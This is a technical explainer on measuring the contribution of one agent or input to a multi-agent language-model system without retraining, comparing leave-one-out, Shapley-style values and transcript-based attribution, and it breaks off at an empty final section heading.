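# Estimating how much one agent or input affects the answer of a group of language models, without retraining

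## Groups of language models and the effect of one member

A language model is a program that continues a text. Developers now often run several copies of a model, or several different models, on the same task. Each running copy, called an agent, has its own prompt and role, and the agents exchange messages before the group returns a single answer. Such groups write software, handle office workflows and suggest medical diagnoses. Because their answers come out of a long exchange, it is hard to see which agent was responsible for what. An obvious way to find out is to ask what the group would have answered without one of its members. The main difficulty is working that out correctly and with little computation.

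### How the groups work

The best-studied arrangement is the form of debate described in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each agent first answers the question alone and writes down its reasoning. Each agent then receives the other agents' answers in its prompt, with a request to consider them and give an updated answer. The agents repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, and the group's answer is the one most agents hold at the end. Du and colleagues mainly used three copies of one model and two rounds.

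In one of their examples, two agents count the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent guesses and answers 225. The second works out that there are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and gives the correct total, 595. After reading this, the first agent corrects the rubies but gets the emeralds wrong and answers 560. One round later it switches to 595. The transcript doesn't show whether it would have reached 595 alone.

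Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, put the protocol into symbols that are useful later on. Agent $i$ gives a first answer $y_{i,0}$ to the question $x$. In round $t$ it produces

$$y_{i,t} = D\big(x;\ \{y_{j,t-1}\}\big),$$

where the braces hold the previous round's answers from the agents it can see, and $D$ stands for one round of debate. After $T$ rounds a voting rule $V$ returns the most common of the final answers, $y_T = V(y_{1,T},\dots,y_{n,T})$. With $T=0$ there is no debate at all, just a vote among strangers.

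Other groups have a leader. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a centralized design in which an orchestrator assigns subtasks, exchanges findings with each worker over several rounds and writes the final answer itself, without a vote. Removing the orchestrator may leave the group unable to produce an answer, whereas a debate can continue with one fewer debater.

### Taking one member away

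Write $v(G)$ for the result of the whole group $G$, for instance the share of questions it gets right. The removal effect of agent $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = v(G \setminus \{i\}) - v(G),$$

the result without the agent minus the result with everyone. For a success score, a negative value means that the agent helped. Lu and colleagues define $v$ as an average over questions and also over the randomness in the models' output, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions.

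Leave-one-out estimates each agent's removal effect by removing that agent alone and keeping all the others. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) applied it to debates in *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*, removing the agent from the start and having the rest debate afresh. In one of their groups, two stronger agents and a weaker one answered multiple-choice exam questions. The group scored 66.7% with all three agents and 56.8% without one of the strong ones, a removal effect of −9.9 points. In a group of five, where three other strong agents remained, the same removal lowered the score from 65.3% to 64.9%. Each of these figures has a stated error of more than four points, so the second effect is indistinguishable from zero.

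Leave-one-out is also used in data valuation, which estimates how much a single training example contributed to a model. The direct test there requires dropping the example and training the model again. Removing an agent from a group leaves the models' weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged. It changes only which prompts run and what text they contain, so the test requires more inference, meaning more calls to existing models, but no retraining. Comparisons of whole group designs can also leave the weights unchanged. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) used frozen weights to measure the effect of the design separately from that of training.

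### Who decides a vote

A small vote shows what leave-one-out can and can't detect. If three agents answer A, A and B, the group answers A by majority. Removing either A-voter leaves a tie, and if a coin flip breaks ties, the probability that the group answers A falls from 1 to one half. Removing the B-voter changes nothing, so its measured effect is zero.

If a fourth agent joins and also answers A, removing any one agent still leaves A the winner, so leave-one-out gives every agent a removal effect of zero. Yet the three A-voters together determine the answer, because removing all three would change it to B. If the other votes stay the same, removing one agent can change the result only when the winner leads by one vote or less.

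*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) treats this as leave-one-out degenerating under redundancy. A zero here means that the group could spare that one agent, not that the agent contributed nothing or that all three A-voters could be dismissed at once. The Shapley value, which averages an agent's effect over all the subgroups it could join, divides the credit instead. In *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), when two steps share responsibility for a failure, it assigns half to each.

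The condition that the other votes stay put matters a lot, though. Suppose that two of the three A-voters started out at B and changed their answer after reading the third one's argument. Removing the third agent's vote doesn't change the result, since A still wins by two to one. But rerunning the debate without that agent might end with everyone answering B, in which case its argument determined the result even though its final vote had no effect.

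Debates often produce this situation. Du and colleagues found that debating agents almost always settled on a single answer, and in a unanimous group of three or more, changing one vote does not change the majority answer. Agreement is also weak evidence that the answer is correct. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) had five copies of a small open model debate hard exam questions. All five ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when five answers were drawn independently.

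### Changing the answer and changing the score

An agent can also strongly affect individual answers without affecting accuracy. Suppose a group answers 100 questions, and removing one agent turns 8 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right. The removal effect on accuracy is zero, even though at least 16 answers changed (more if some wrong answers became different wrong answers). An auditor examining a particular decision therefore needs the effect on that answer, while someone deciding whether to keep paying for the agent will mostly want the effect on accuracy.

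Such cancellation does occur. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) compared debate with plain voting and found debate only slightly ahead on average, with many wins and losses offsetting one another. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, offer a way to keep the books. They write the gain of debate over a vote on the first answers as

$$\text{gain} = H R + P_0 I - P_1 L .$$

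$H$ is the share of questions on which at least one agent had the right answer but the majority was wrong, and $R$ is the fraction of these that debate corrects. $P_0$ is the share on which no agent was right at first, and $I$ is the fraction of these that the group gets right after debate. $P_1$ is the share that the vote already had right, and $L$ is the fraction of these that debate makes wrong. A single accuracy figure does not show these gains and losses separately. One can use the same breakdown for the removal of an agent, comparing the full group with the reduced group instead of debate with the vote.

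In Choi and colleagues' theoretical model, the cancellation is exact. Each agent holds a belief over the possible answers and updates it by adding a count of the answers it has just read. Under this rule, an agent's beliefs and answers can change a lot between rounds, but its expected belief in the correct answer stays the same (a martingale). Real agents may well do better, since they can respond to how good an argument is as well as how common it is.

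### How much debate adds

How much removing one member can affect a group's answers depends on how much the group gains from its members, and estimates of that gain have fallen since 2023. On a hundred grade-school maths problems, Du and colleagues reported accuracy of 85% for debate, 81% for a majority vote and 77% for one agent, each with an error of about four points, but the debate made more model calls than the vote. Later studies mostly compare debate with self-consistency, which samples many answers from one model and takes the most common, and they often try to give both methods the same computing budget.

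Debate has not done well in these comparisons. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate frameworks on nine benchmarks with four models. No framework beat chain-of-thought prompting, where a single model reasons step by step, in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Choi and colleagues compared debate with a vote among five agents taken before any exchange. With one small open model, the vote averaged 76.9% over seven tasks and the best debate variant averaged 73.8%. Nearly all of that gap comes from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and debate scored 76%. The two were about level on the other six tasks.

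Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, give perhaps the cleanest comparison of debate and voting. They tested 23 small open models and allowed each method nine generated answers. Debate had three agents over three rounds, and voting had nine independent samples. A single agent averaged 80.4%, debate 84.4% and voting 84.8%. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting because the agents repeatedly read each other's answers. In a separate test of the number of rounds, nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. Debate between different models did no better, scoring 1.04 points below a vote over the same models. Zhang and colleagues had found that mixing models improves debate, but their baseline was debate with one model, which is easier to beat than a vote.

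*Think More or Read More?* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In its analysis, the tokens an agent spends reading its peers' messages come out of the budget for its own reasoning, so self-consistency does at least as well as debate on the same token budget, unless those messages increase what the agent can solve. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine published studies and found that multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points below sampled or budget-matched baselines on average and were not ahead in 74% of the comparisons. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and he states that the average describes this hand-picked set, not the literature as a whole.

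Zhao and colleagues report the opposite. With Qwen3-4B, a small model, their ordinary debate averaged 74.79% over eight tests, against 71.58% for a vote over twenty samples. I would not rely on the size of that difference, because 2.5 of the 3.2 points come from one sixty-question test, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that test, debate leads by 0.8 points.

Overall, debate clearly beats a single answer and roughly ties with a vote of the same size. If the agents are identical and have all read the same material, removing one should therefore have only a small effect on accuracy. In the data from Ferreira and colleagues, three agents debating for three rounds scored four points higher than one agent, so removing one of the three should rarely lower accuracy by more than that on average. This rule of thumb covers only the help a member gives, and a bad member can do harm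 that is unrelated to the gain from debate. When Cui and colleagues removed the weak agent from a group of three, accuracy on maths problems rose from 76.1% to 81.5%.

One member is more likely to have a large effect when the members differ in strength or role, or when each holds evidence that the others lack. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all agents see the same context, exchanging messages cannot add information about the answer. If the evidence is divided among them, messages can add information, but the group still has to use it. In his test, five agents each saw four shared clues favouring a wrong candidate and two of six further clues favouring the right one. After debate, the agents chose the right candidate in 18.2% of cases, below the 25% expected from random guessing, while a single pass over all the evidence got 92.5%. Every agent mentioned all its private clues in only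 6% of cases. An agent with unique evidence may therefore have little effect on the result because the evidence never reaches the others.

Nearly all these results come from small or older models. Ferreira and colleagues deliberately chose small models because debate can't improve the answers of a model that already gets everything right.

### Uses, and four ways to estimate

Removal effects help a developer find weak agents to improve, redundant agents to drop, and harmful agents, including any set up to mislead the group. They are also useful in audits. Lu and colleagues found that, in a group of medical agents, some that improved diagnostic accuracy lowered the group's score for ethical behaviour. They raised the ethics score while maintaining accuracy by intervening on the counterproductive roles.

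There are four main ways to estimate the effect of one agent or input. Exact removal runs the group again without the agent, and its result is the reference for the other methods, which need less computation. Instructed disregard, which Cui and colleagues published as IntrospecLOO, adds a round after the debate in which the remaining agents are told to ignore one agent and answer again. Message deletion removes an agent's messages, or a document, from the context and repeats only the later step or steps. Judge prediction uses a separate model to estimate, without rerunning anything, whether the group would have succeeded without the agent.

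## Deciding what to remove and what to measure

To test a group without one of its agents, a developer could delete the agent, give its role to a cheaper model, or keep the model and rewrite its prompt. The same agent may look vital under one of these changes and dispensable under another. The result also depends on which other agents remain in the group and on what the developer scores. Lu and colleagues put these choices into a single formula and then varied them one at a time on the same groups.

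### The general formula

Let $v_b(S)$ be the group's average score after a developer changes every agent in the set $S$ and leaves the others alone. The letter $b$ stands for the kind of change. If the change is removal, $v_b(S)$ equals $v(G\setminus S)$, the score of the agents that remain. The effect of changing agent $i$ is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq G\setminus\{i\}} w_i(S)\,\big[v_b(S\cup\{i\})-v_b(S)\big].$$

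The effect of agent $i$ is the weighted average of how far the score moves when agent $i$ changes in a group where the agents in $S$ have already changed. The average covers every set $S$ that leaves out agent $i$, with weights $w_i(S)$. As before, a negative effect means that the group did worse.

Using the formula requires choosing the change, the weights and the score. Lu and colleagues made three kinds of change. Removal takes the agent out. Model replacement puts a different model in the same role, with the same prompt and tools. Prompt optimisation keeps the model and improves its prompt. They also tried judge prediction, but it often failed to match the real outcome of a removal. The score can be anything computed from a record of the run, such as success, failures or tokens used, so an agent can have no effect on accuracy but a large effect on token use.

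The weights determine which versions of the group count. Leave-one-out gives all the weight to the empty set, where nobody else has changed:

$$\phi_i^{\text{LOO}}=v_b(\{i\})-v_b(\varnothing).$$

With removal as the change, this is the removal effect $\Delta_i$ from before. The Shapley value uses every set, with

$$w_i(S)=\frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents. Each size of $S$ gets a total weight of $1/n$, and the sets of that size divide it equally.

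### A three-agent example

Suppose three agents work through 100 office tasks. An analytics agent can do 50 of them. Two email agents have the same role and tools, and each can do the same 30 other tasks. None of the agents can do the last 20. Including the analytics agent adds 50 to a group's score, and including one or both email agents adds 30, so all three agents together score 80.

Leave-one-out removes each of the three agents in turn and measures the change in score. Removing the analytics agent lowers the score from 80 to 30, an effect of −50. Removing either email agent has an effect of 0 because the other does the same tasks.

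The Shapley value for one email agent needs four comparisons:

| Agents already removed | Score before | Score after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80 | 80 | 0 | 1/3 |
| analytics agent | 30 | 30 | 0 | 1/6 |
| other email agent | 80 | 50 | −30 | 1/6 |
| both of these | 30 | 0 | −30 | 1/3 |

The weighted average is −5 − 10 = −15, and it is the same for the other email agent. Removing the analytics agent loses the group 50 tasks whichever other agents are missing, so its Shapley value is −50, the same as under leave-one-out.

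The three Shapley values add up to −80, the difference between the full group and no group. The leave-one-out effects add up to −50, and the missing 30 are the tasks that the two email agents share. A developer deciding whether to drop one email agent should still use leave-one-out, because dropping one loses no tasks and dropping both loses 30, so no actual removal loses 15. The −15 is each email agent's fair share of the credit for those 30 tasks, and it is useful for finding agents whose work matters even though another agent could cover it.

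Two variants of the Shapley value take account of how the group is organised. The Owen value divides the agents into teams, then shares credit between the teams and within each one. Suppose an orchestrator and five workers score 60 together and nothing if anyone is missing. The Shapley value is −10 for all six. If the workers form one team and the orchestrator another, the Owen value is −30 for the orchestrator and −6 for each worker. The Myerson value instead uses the communication links to split each set of agents into clusters whose members can exchange messages, then adds up the clusters' separate effects. If everyone can talk to everyone, each set is a single cluster and the Myerson value equals the Shapley value.

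### Four benchmarks and four layouts

Lu and colleagues built their groups from GPT-5.4 agents and tested them on four benchmarks. PlanCraft has crafting problems from the game Minecraft. WorkBench has office tasks in a simulated company with calendars, email and customer records. BrowseComp-Plus has research questions to answer from a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. LiveCodeBench has competitive-programming problems.

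Each benchmark had four or five workers with different roles and often different tools. On LiveCodeBench, for example, only the Coder could edit the program and only the Tester could run it, while the Planner and Reviewer could only read it and comment. Groups without the Coder therefore always scored zero.

The workers were arranged in four layouts. In the independent layout they never exchanged messages, and the group returned the first successful attempt. In the decentralised layout they shared findings with all their peers after each round. The centralised layout added an orchestrator that handled all communication between workers, and the hybrid layout had both an orchestrator and direct links between workers. The independent layout's rule works only if someone can recognise a success. Under it, removing a worker matters only on tasks that no other worker solved.

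Lu and colleagues kept the groups small so that they could run every coalition, which for six agents means 63 groups. They used 100 tasks per benchmark to estimate the effects and repeated each configuration three times.

### Removing an agent and replacing its model

To compare how concentrated the effects are, Lu and colleagues used normalised entropy,

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

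where $p_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the total, ignoring signs. $H$ is 0 if one agent has all the effect and 1 if everyone has an equal share. In the office example the Shapley values have an entropy of 0.84, while the leave-one-out effects have an entropy of 0 because the analytics agent is the only one with any effect.

In the centralised PlanCraft group, the Shapley values had an entropy of 0.580 under removal and 0.929 under model replacement. The orchestrator accounts for much of this difference. Across every centralised and hybrid group, removing it had a Shapley value between −0.16 and −0.34, on a scale where 1 means all tasks succeed. Giving its role to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, had an effect between −0.04 and +0.03. These groups needed an orchestrator, but they performed about equally well with either model in that role.

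How much an orchestrator appears to matter when it is removed depends partly on the scoring rule. A group that can't run without its orchestrator commonly scores zero. Lu and colleagues warn that this mixes up what an agent contributes to the task with its role in keeping the system running. A large removal effect is therefore a poor reason to spend money on a better model for the orchestrator.

The contrast in entropy is also less robust than it appears from the two PlanCraft figures, and the direct comparison of the orchestrator's effects is better evidence. With Shapley values, importance was spread more evenly under replacement than under removal in all eight centralised and hybrid groups, but with leave-one-out this was true in six. Centralised PlanCraft was one of the two exceptions, with an entropy of 0.534 under removal and 0.387 under replacement. Entropy also doesn't measure how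 large the effects are. The median effect of replacing a model was only 0.012, about half that of removing an agent, and random errors in several near-zero effects can look like evenly shared importance.

The agents that gain most from prompt optimisation are different again. Removing the LiveCodeBench Coder had a Shapley value of −0.62 in the independent layout and −0.64 in the decentralised one, the largest in the study, but improving its prompt gained only 0.02 to 0.03. An agent can be indispensable and already perform close to its best, so the effect of removing it does not show whether a better prompt would help.

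### Accuracy and ethics in a medical group

The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of change. Lu and colleagues found accuracy and ethics at odds in MDTeamGPT, a simulated medical consultation. One agent assigns the case to specialists, who discuss it over several rounds, and a lead physician summarises. One reviewer then checks the result for safety, and another extracts the reasoning for future cases. Every agent ran on GPT-5-mini. Lu and colleagues replaced the model in one role at a time with Qwen 3.5 27B and measured the leave-one-out effect on 100 diagnostic exam questions and on a separate set of medical ethics questions.

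The agents' rankings by effect on diagnostic accuracy and by effect on the ethics score were nearly opposite. Replacing the specialist's model lowered accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 0.06, more than any other replacement did. The safety reviewer was an exception, since replacing its model lowered accuracy by 0.010 and the ethics score by 0.08.

On 100 questions, a drop of 0.010 in accuracy amounts to one question. Differences that small can't support a firm ranking, so the evidence for the accuracy side of the reversal is weak, though the ethics effects are several times larger. The results also apply to GPT-5-mini in these roles, not to the roles themselves. The improvement in ethics mentioned earlier came from replacing the models of three agents, not from removing agents, so the specialist's result doesn't show that the group would behave more ethically without specialists.

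### When leave-one-out is enough

For a group of $n$ agents, leave-one-out needs $n+1$ configurations and the Shapley value needs nearly $2^n$. If both methods rank the agents in the same order, there is little reason to compute the Shapley value. Lu and colleagues measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over benchmarks and layouts, the correlation ranged from 0.66 for model replacement to 0.82 for removal. In a group of five, one swap of adjacent agents lowers the correlation to 0.9, so these averages allow for a fair amount of disagreement in the middle of the order. The top of the order was more stable. In a repeat with other models, the two methods ranked the same agent first in 39 of 47 settings, and acting on either ranking led to nearly the same results.

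Leave-one-out agreed best with Shapley values in groups with one essential agent, such as an orchestrator or the Coder. This is because, if a group scores zero without its orchestrator, removing a worker makes no difference in any coalition that lacks the orchestrator, and these coalitions are mostly small. The worker's Shapley value therefore comes mainly from large coalitions, which resemble the full group that leave-one-out uses. With six agents, the comparison with the full group normally has one sixth of the weight in the Shapley average, but it has one third of the weight that remains after excluding coalitions without the orchestrator. When Lu and colleagues recomputed the Shapley values with the essential agent always present, agreement with leave-one-out on the remaining agents fell by 0.113 on average.

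*Agent That Matters*, a paper with almost the same title, reports a similar result for MetaGPT, a simulated software company. MetaGPT's Product Manager is a veto player: the group fails without it. In this case, leave-one-out is a reliable substitute for the Shapley value and the related Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally.

The method did worst on WorkBench. For removal, the correlation was 0.90 in the centralised layout, 0.50 in the independent one and 0.10 in the decentralised one. Two of the five WorkBench workers have the same job, handling customer records and email with identical tools. As in the office example, leave-one-out gives each of them an effect near zero, whereas the Shapley value also counts the smaller groups that include only one of them.

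This redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because leave-one-out gave near-zero effects for most of the five workers, and only two of the five share a role. When Lu and colleagues repeated the test with DeepSeek agents, the correlations in the same two layouts were again low, at 0.36 and 0.10. They attributed this to a ceiling effect, since the full group's score had levelled off and adding or removing one worker made little difference. Noise largely determines the order of the effects when most of them are close to zero.

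Jiang and colleagues found weaker agreement in a medical group where three agents answered separate parts of a question and a final step pooled their answers. Over 50 cases, Kendall's rank correlation between leave-one-out and the exact Shapley value was 0.575, and with a fourth agent it was 0.443. (Kendall's measure usually gives lower values than Spearman's, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from Lu and colleagues.) In one case the Shapley values, counted here as positive contributions, were 3, 11 and 0, and leave-one-out gave 0, 8 and 0. These are exactly the numbers one would get if two agents both covered the same 6 points and the second covered 8 more by itself, although Jiang and colleagues present the case as a loss of credit without redundancy.

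Leave-one-out is therefore a reasonable default for a group with a clear leader or an agent with a unique specialty, but a poor one for agents that work in parallel and have overlapping abilities. Removing suspected duplicates together is a simple precaution in that case.

Lu and colleagues report that leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than the methods that average over coalitions, but only 2.2 to 3.3 times fewer when agents were actually removed. Removed agents use no tokens, so the small coalitions that leave-one-out skips would have used few tokens anyway. Under model replacement, every agent still runs in every coalition. The 11.9 figure comes from replacement on WorkBench, where leave-one-out cost $53 instead of $282. That is about a fivefold saving, presumably smaller than the saving in tokens because many of the extra tokens came from the cheaper substitute model.

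### Reusing earlier outputs

Another way to reduce computation is to keep the Shapley value but avoid running the same step twice. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with DAG-Shapley, which applies to groups that form a directed acyclic graph, where messages never return to an earlier agent.

Their group trades shares and has seven agents in three layers. Three analysts read the news, the price history and the company accounts. Three outlook agents, one optimistic, one pessimistic and one neutral, read only the analysts' summaries. A trader reads the outlooks and decides. The score is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a risk-free investment divided by how much the returns vary.

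DAG-Shapley first discards the coalitions that can't produce a decision. A working coalition needs the trader, at least one of the three analysts and at least one of the three outlook agents. There are seven ways to choose the analysts and seven ways to choose the outlook agents, so 49 of the 128 possible coalitions remain. DAG-Shapley gives the others a score of zero without running them.

The method then stores every output. The news analyst reads the same news whoever else is in the group, so it runs once. An outlook agent's input depends only on which analysts are present, so each of the three runs seven times, once for each choice of analysts. Only the trader has to run for all 49 coalitions. The total is

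$$3+(7\times 3)+49=73\text{ calls}.$$

Xia and colleagues compare this with 448 calls and report a reduction of 83.7%. The arithmetic is right, but the baseline is inflated because it runs every agent afresh in all 128 coalitions, including 79 that cannot reach a decision and need not be run. Running the other 49 from scratch takes 217 calls. Storing outputs reduces that by 66%, which is still a large saving, and the rest of the reported reduction comes from skipping the coalitions that cannot reach a decision. Leave-one-out could also reuse stored outputs, and would need only 22 calls for this group: seven for the full group, four for each analyst removed, and one for each outlook agent removed.

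Xia and colleagues say their results are identical to the ordinary Shapley values, but they give no figures to support this. It would be true if each agent always produced the same output from the same input. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero, but this doesn't guarantee identical outputs. When Jiang and colleagues had a judge model check an answer against the same scoring items three times at temperature zero, its verdicts differed on about 5% of the items. Storing outputs also means that one odd summary from the news analyst enters all 28 working coalitions that include that analyst. The Shapley values then describe one sample of each agent's behaviour, and the only way to see how much they vary is to repeat the whole calculation.

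Scoring broken groups as zero causes a further problem when scores can be negative. In the falling market of early 2025, the group trading Nvidia shares with fixed prompts had a Sharpe ratio of −2.78. A group with no trader scores zero, which is better. Leave-one-out would therefore rank the trader as the most harmful agent, only because the others cannot lose money without it.

Reusing stored outputs helps much less with debates. Each agent's first answer is the same in every coalition, but its later answers depend on which other agents took part. If three agents each answer once and then revise twice, running all seven coalitions takes 36 calls, and reusing the first answers reduces this only to 27.

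### Reading contributions from the run that took place

All of these scores compare the real group with groups that never ran in the original deployment. Jiang and colleagues object that when one agent is missing, later agents read and write different things, so the scores compare two separate conversations, each with its own random variation. They argue that credit should instead go to the content each agent added to the conversation that actually happened.

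In *Dynamic LLM-Agent Network* (2023), Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe DyLAN, an older method with the same aim. Each agent rates the messages it receives from other agents, and DyLAN uses these ratings to pass credit backwards from the final answer. If the last agent gives 70% of its rating to agent B, and B gives half of its rating to agent C, then C receives 35% by that route. This requires no second run, and two agents doing the same good work can both score well, whereas leave-one-out would give them zero. But because the score depends on the agents' ratings, a persuasive wrong argument can earn a high one, and a high rating is no evidence that the answer would have been different without the message.

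Jiang and colleagues' method, Semantic Cooperative Games, analyzes content instead of opinions. It needs a list of the points in the final answer that earn marks. A language model reads the transcript backwards from each point and decides whether an agent introduced the point, repeated it or derived it from earlier statements. This produces a logical expression for each point, showing which agents together were enough to support it. The method then computes Shapley values from these expressions without running the group again.

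One of their examples is a patient with chest pain. Agent A picks out the patient's details and symptoms from the medical record. Agent B uses them to diagnose a heart attack and to work out a reduced dose of an anticoagulant. Agent C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the record, and agent D writes the prescription. The diagnosis is worth 10 points and has two routes, A with B, or C alone. With $x_A=1$ if agent A is present and 0 if not, and likewise for the others, the expression for the diagnosis is

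$$f=x_Ax_B+x_C-x_Ax_Bx_C .$$

The agents in each product share its coefficient equally. Agents A and B therefore get $10\,(\tfrac12-\tfrac13)\approx1.67$ points each, and C gets $10\,(1-\tfrac13)\approx6.67$. The prescription is worth 20 points and needs A, B and D, who get 6.67 each. The totals are 8.33 each for A and B, and 6.67 each for C and D. Leave-one-out on the same expressions would give C nothing, because A and B also reached the diagnosis.

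However, the expression for the prescription treats A as necessary because A noted the patient's low weight, and no transcript can confirm that assumption. If A had been absent, another agent might have found the weight in the record. The method shows whose statements the answer was built from, but not what the group would have answered without them. In a removal experiment, the changes in later messages that Jiang and colleagues regard as a nuisance are part of the effect to be measured.

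On the pooled medical group described above, the method's Kendall correlation with the exact Shapley values was 0.814, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out, and it needed a seventh of the calls. This is a favourable test because the three agents never read each other's work, so its values should in theory match the exact ones. The test also left out scoring items on which the judge model was inconsistent. With four agents, the correlation was 0.665.

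The accuracy of the expressions depends on the model that extracts them. In one case, two agents both said that a patient's ulcers suggested leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, but the extraction credited only one of them. Jiang and colleagues repeated the extraction on 200 transcripts with four other models. The links between statements often had little in common with the original ones, and for two of the models the overlap was about 6%. The rankings of the agents were much more similar, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.96, because different descriptions of the same reasoning usually credited the same agent.

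To check individual links, they deleted the supporting statements from an agent's input and ran that agent again. The statement that supposedly depended on them appeared in 96% of the original runs and 2% of the runs after the deletion. When they reworded the input without removing content, the figure stayed at 96%. So the links the method finds are mostly real, at least for that single step, but this test can't reveal links the method missed. The test is also a counterfactual experiment, which suggests that a method based on a single transcript still needs some re-running to validate it.

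In four more complex workflows, agents with higher scores generally caused larger drops in performance when they were damaged or removed. The average rank correlation between score and performance drop was 0.87 when medium or strong errors were inserted into an agent's output and 0.81 when the agent was removed. Some agents were exceptions because they added little content of their own but controlled what the others received, and an error in their output could make the whole group fail. A low content score therefore does not guarantee that an agent is safe to remove or to leave unprotected.

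## Re-running the group without one agent

Exact removal is the reference for judging methods that use less compute, so errors in it can make their estimates look more or less accurate than they are. Exact removal requires more decisions than one might expect, and its results are often noisy.

### The steps

A developer first fixes the questions and the scoring rule, then runs the full group on every question and keeps all the messages and final answers. Next, the developer decides who, if anyone, does the absent agent's work and how the other agents finish without it. The reduced group then answers the same questions. Because two runs can differ by chance, the developer repeats both versions and compares them question by question.

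Lu and colleagues' definition of a group includes its roles, its communication links and its rule for missing agents. Cui and colleagues used one round of independent answers and two rounds of debate, with 100 or 200 questions per task and five random seeds.

Even a plain debate needs a rule of this kind, because removing one of three debaters leaves two, and if they disagree there is no majority. Cui and colleagues mention only a majority vote, but judging by their scores, ties may have gone to the agent listed first. When they removed a strong agent from a group of three on maths problems, the remaining pair scored 75.7%, the same as its first agent, while its second agent scored 53.6%. The pair's score equals the first agent's in three of the four such cases on maths and multiple-choice questions. The full group had scored 76.1%, so the measured removal effect was −0.4 points. It would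 have been about −11 points if ties had been decided by a coin flip, and about −22 if they had gone to the second agent.

Removing an agent can also have effects the developer didn't intend. Lu and colleagues' decentralised groups stop once 70% agree. If that means 70% of the workers, a group of five needs four to agree, a group of four needs three, and a group of three needs all three. Cui and colleagues cut off prompts that exceeded a model's length limit, so removing one agent might help by leaving room for the others' messages. These side effects are real consequences of dropping the agent, but they are weak evidence of the quality of its work.

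### When the group cannot run

When a group that cannot run without its orchestrator scores zero, the orchestrator's removal effect under leave-one-out is

$$\Delta_{\text{orch}} = 0 - v(G) = -v(G).$$

Calculating the orchestrator's effect requires no re-run, and the result depends only on the whole group's score. If better workers raise that score from 60 to 80, the orchestrator's effect goes from −60 to −80 even though its own work hasn't changed.

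Zero is the right score if the deployed system would return nothing. But a developer who dropped the orchestrator would probably rearrange the group, and the choice of arrangement can affect the result more than anything else in the experiment. On BrowseComp-Plus, the research benchmark, Lu and colleagues' independent workers solved 4% of the tasks, while the other three layouts solved between 42% and 49%. Under the zero rule, removing the orchestrator from the centralised group therefore lowers its score by at least 42 points. If the workers carry on independently, the drop is at least 38 points. If they share their findings instead, the score changes by at most 7 points in either direction.

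A report on exact removal should therefore state the fallback along with the orchestrator's effect. Lu and colleagues' software already includes part of a fallback. It gives the workers a generic plan when it cannot read the orchestrator's plan. A complete fallback would also need a way to choose the final answer.

### What a re-run costs

Cui and colleagues count the cost in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Suppose the full debate has $N$ agents and $T$ rounds, including the first round of independent answers. The question is $Q$ tokens long and each reply is $R$ tokens long. After one removal, $N-1$ agents remain. Each of them reads the question, reads $N-2$ replies in each of the $T-1$ later rounds, and writes $T$ replies of its own. The re-run therefore uses

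$$(N-1)\big(Q + R(N-2)(T-1) + RT\big)$$

tokens per question. With four agents, three rounds, a question of 200 tokens and replies of 300 tokens, this is $3\,(200+1200+900)=6{,}900$.

The formula counts each text once per reader. Language models keep no memory between calls, however, so many systems send the whole conversation again each time. The three prompts to each agent then have 200, 1,100 and 2,000 tokens. Adding the 900 tokens that the agent writes gives 4,200 per agent and 12,600 for the re-run. In general, the total becomes

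$$(N-1)\Big(TQ + (N-1)R\,\tfrac{T(T-1)}{2} + RT\Big),$$

which grows with the square of the number of rounds. All of the extra tokens are input, which providers often sell more cheaply than output, so the bill may rise by less than the token count.

These figures are for removing one agent. Testing all four in turn takes 50,400 tokens per question with the history included, on top of 20,400 for the full debate. With 200 questions and five repeats, the experiment uses about 71 million tokens. The number of tokens needed to test one removal grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, so the number needed to test every agent grows roughly with the cube. Instructed disregard avoids most of this token use because it only adds one round to the existing debate.

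The remaining agents' first answers don't depend on who else takes part, so they can be reused. In this example, that saves 1,500 tokens per re-run, reducing the total from 6,900 to 5,400 or from 12,600 to 11,100. It also removes a source of noise, because the remaining agents begin both debates with the same answers. In one of Cui and colleagues' case studies, four agents had to find the probability that draws from a box of four white and four black balls alternate in colour. The correct answer is 1/35. An agent called Bob first rejected all the options, then switched to 1/8, and reached 1/35 only in the last round. In the re-run without an agent called David, Bob gave the same first reply but chose 1/35 one round earlier, although the calculation he based it on gave 8/35.

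Reuse doesn't work if the first prompt depends on which agents are in the group. Lu and colleagues' orchestrator writes one subtask for each worker before the work begins, so removing a worker can change the other workers' instructions.

The cost of re-running real groups with tools varies widely. Lu and colleagues paid 44 dollars on WorkBench and 1,857 dollars on BrowseComp-Plus for one run of leave-one-out by exact removal on 100 tasks in all four layouts. That is roughly two cents per task and group on WorkBench and somewhat under a dollar on BrowseComp-Plus.

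### Noise and the number of questions

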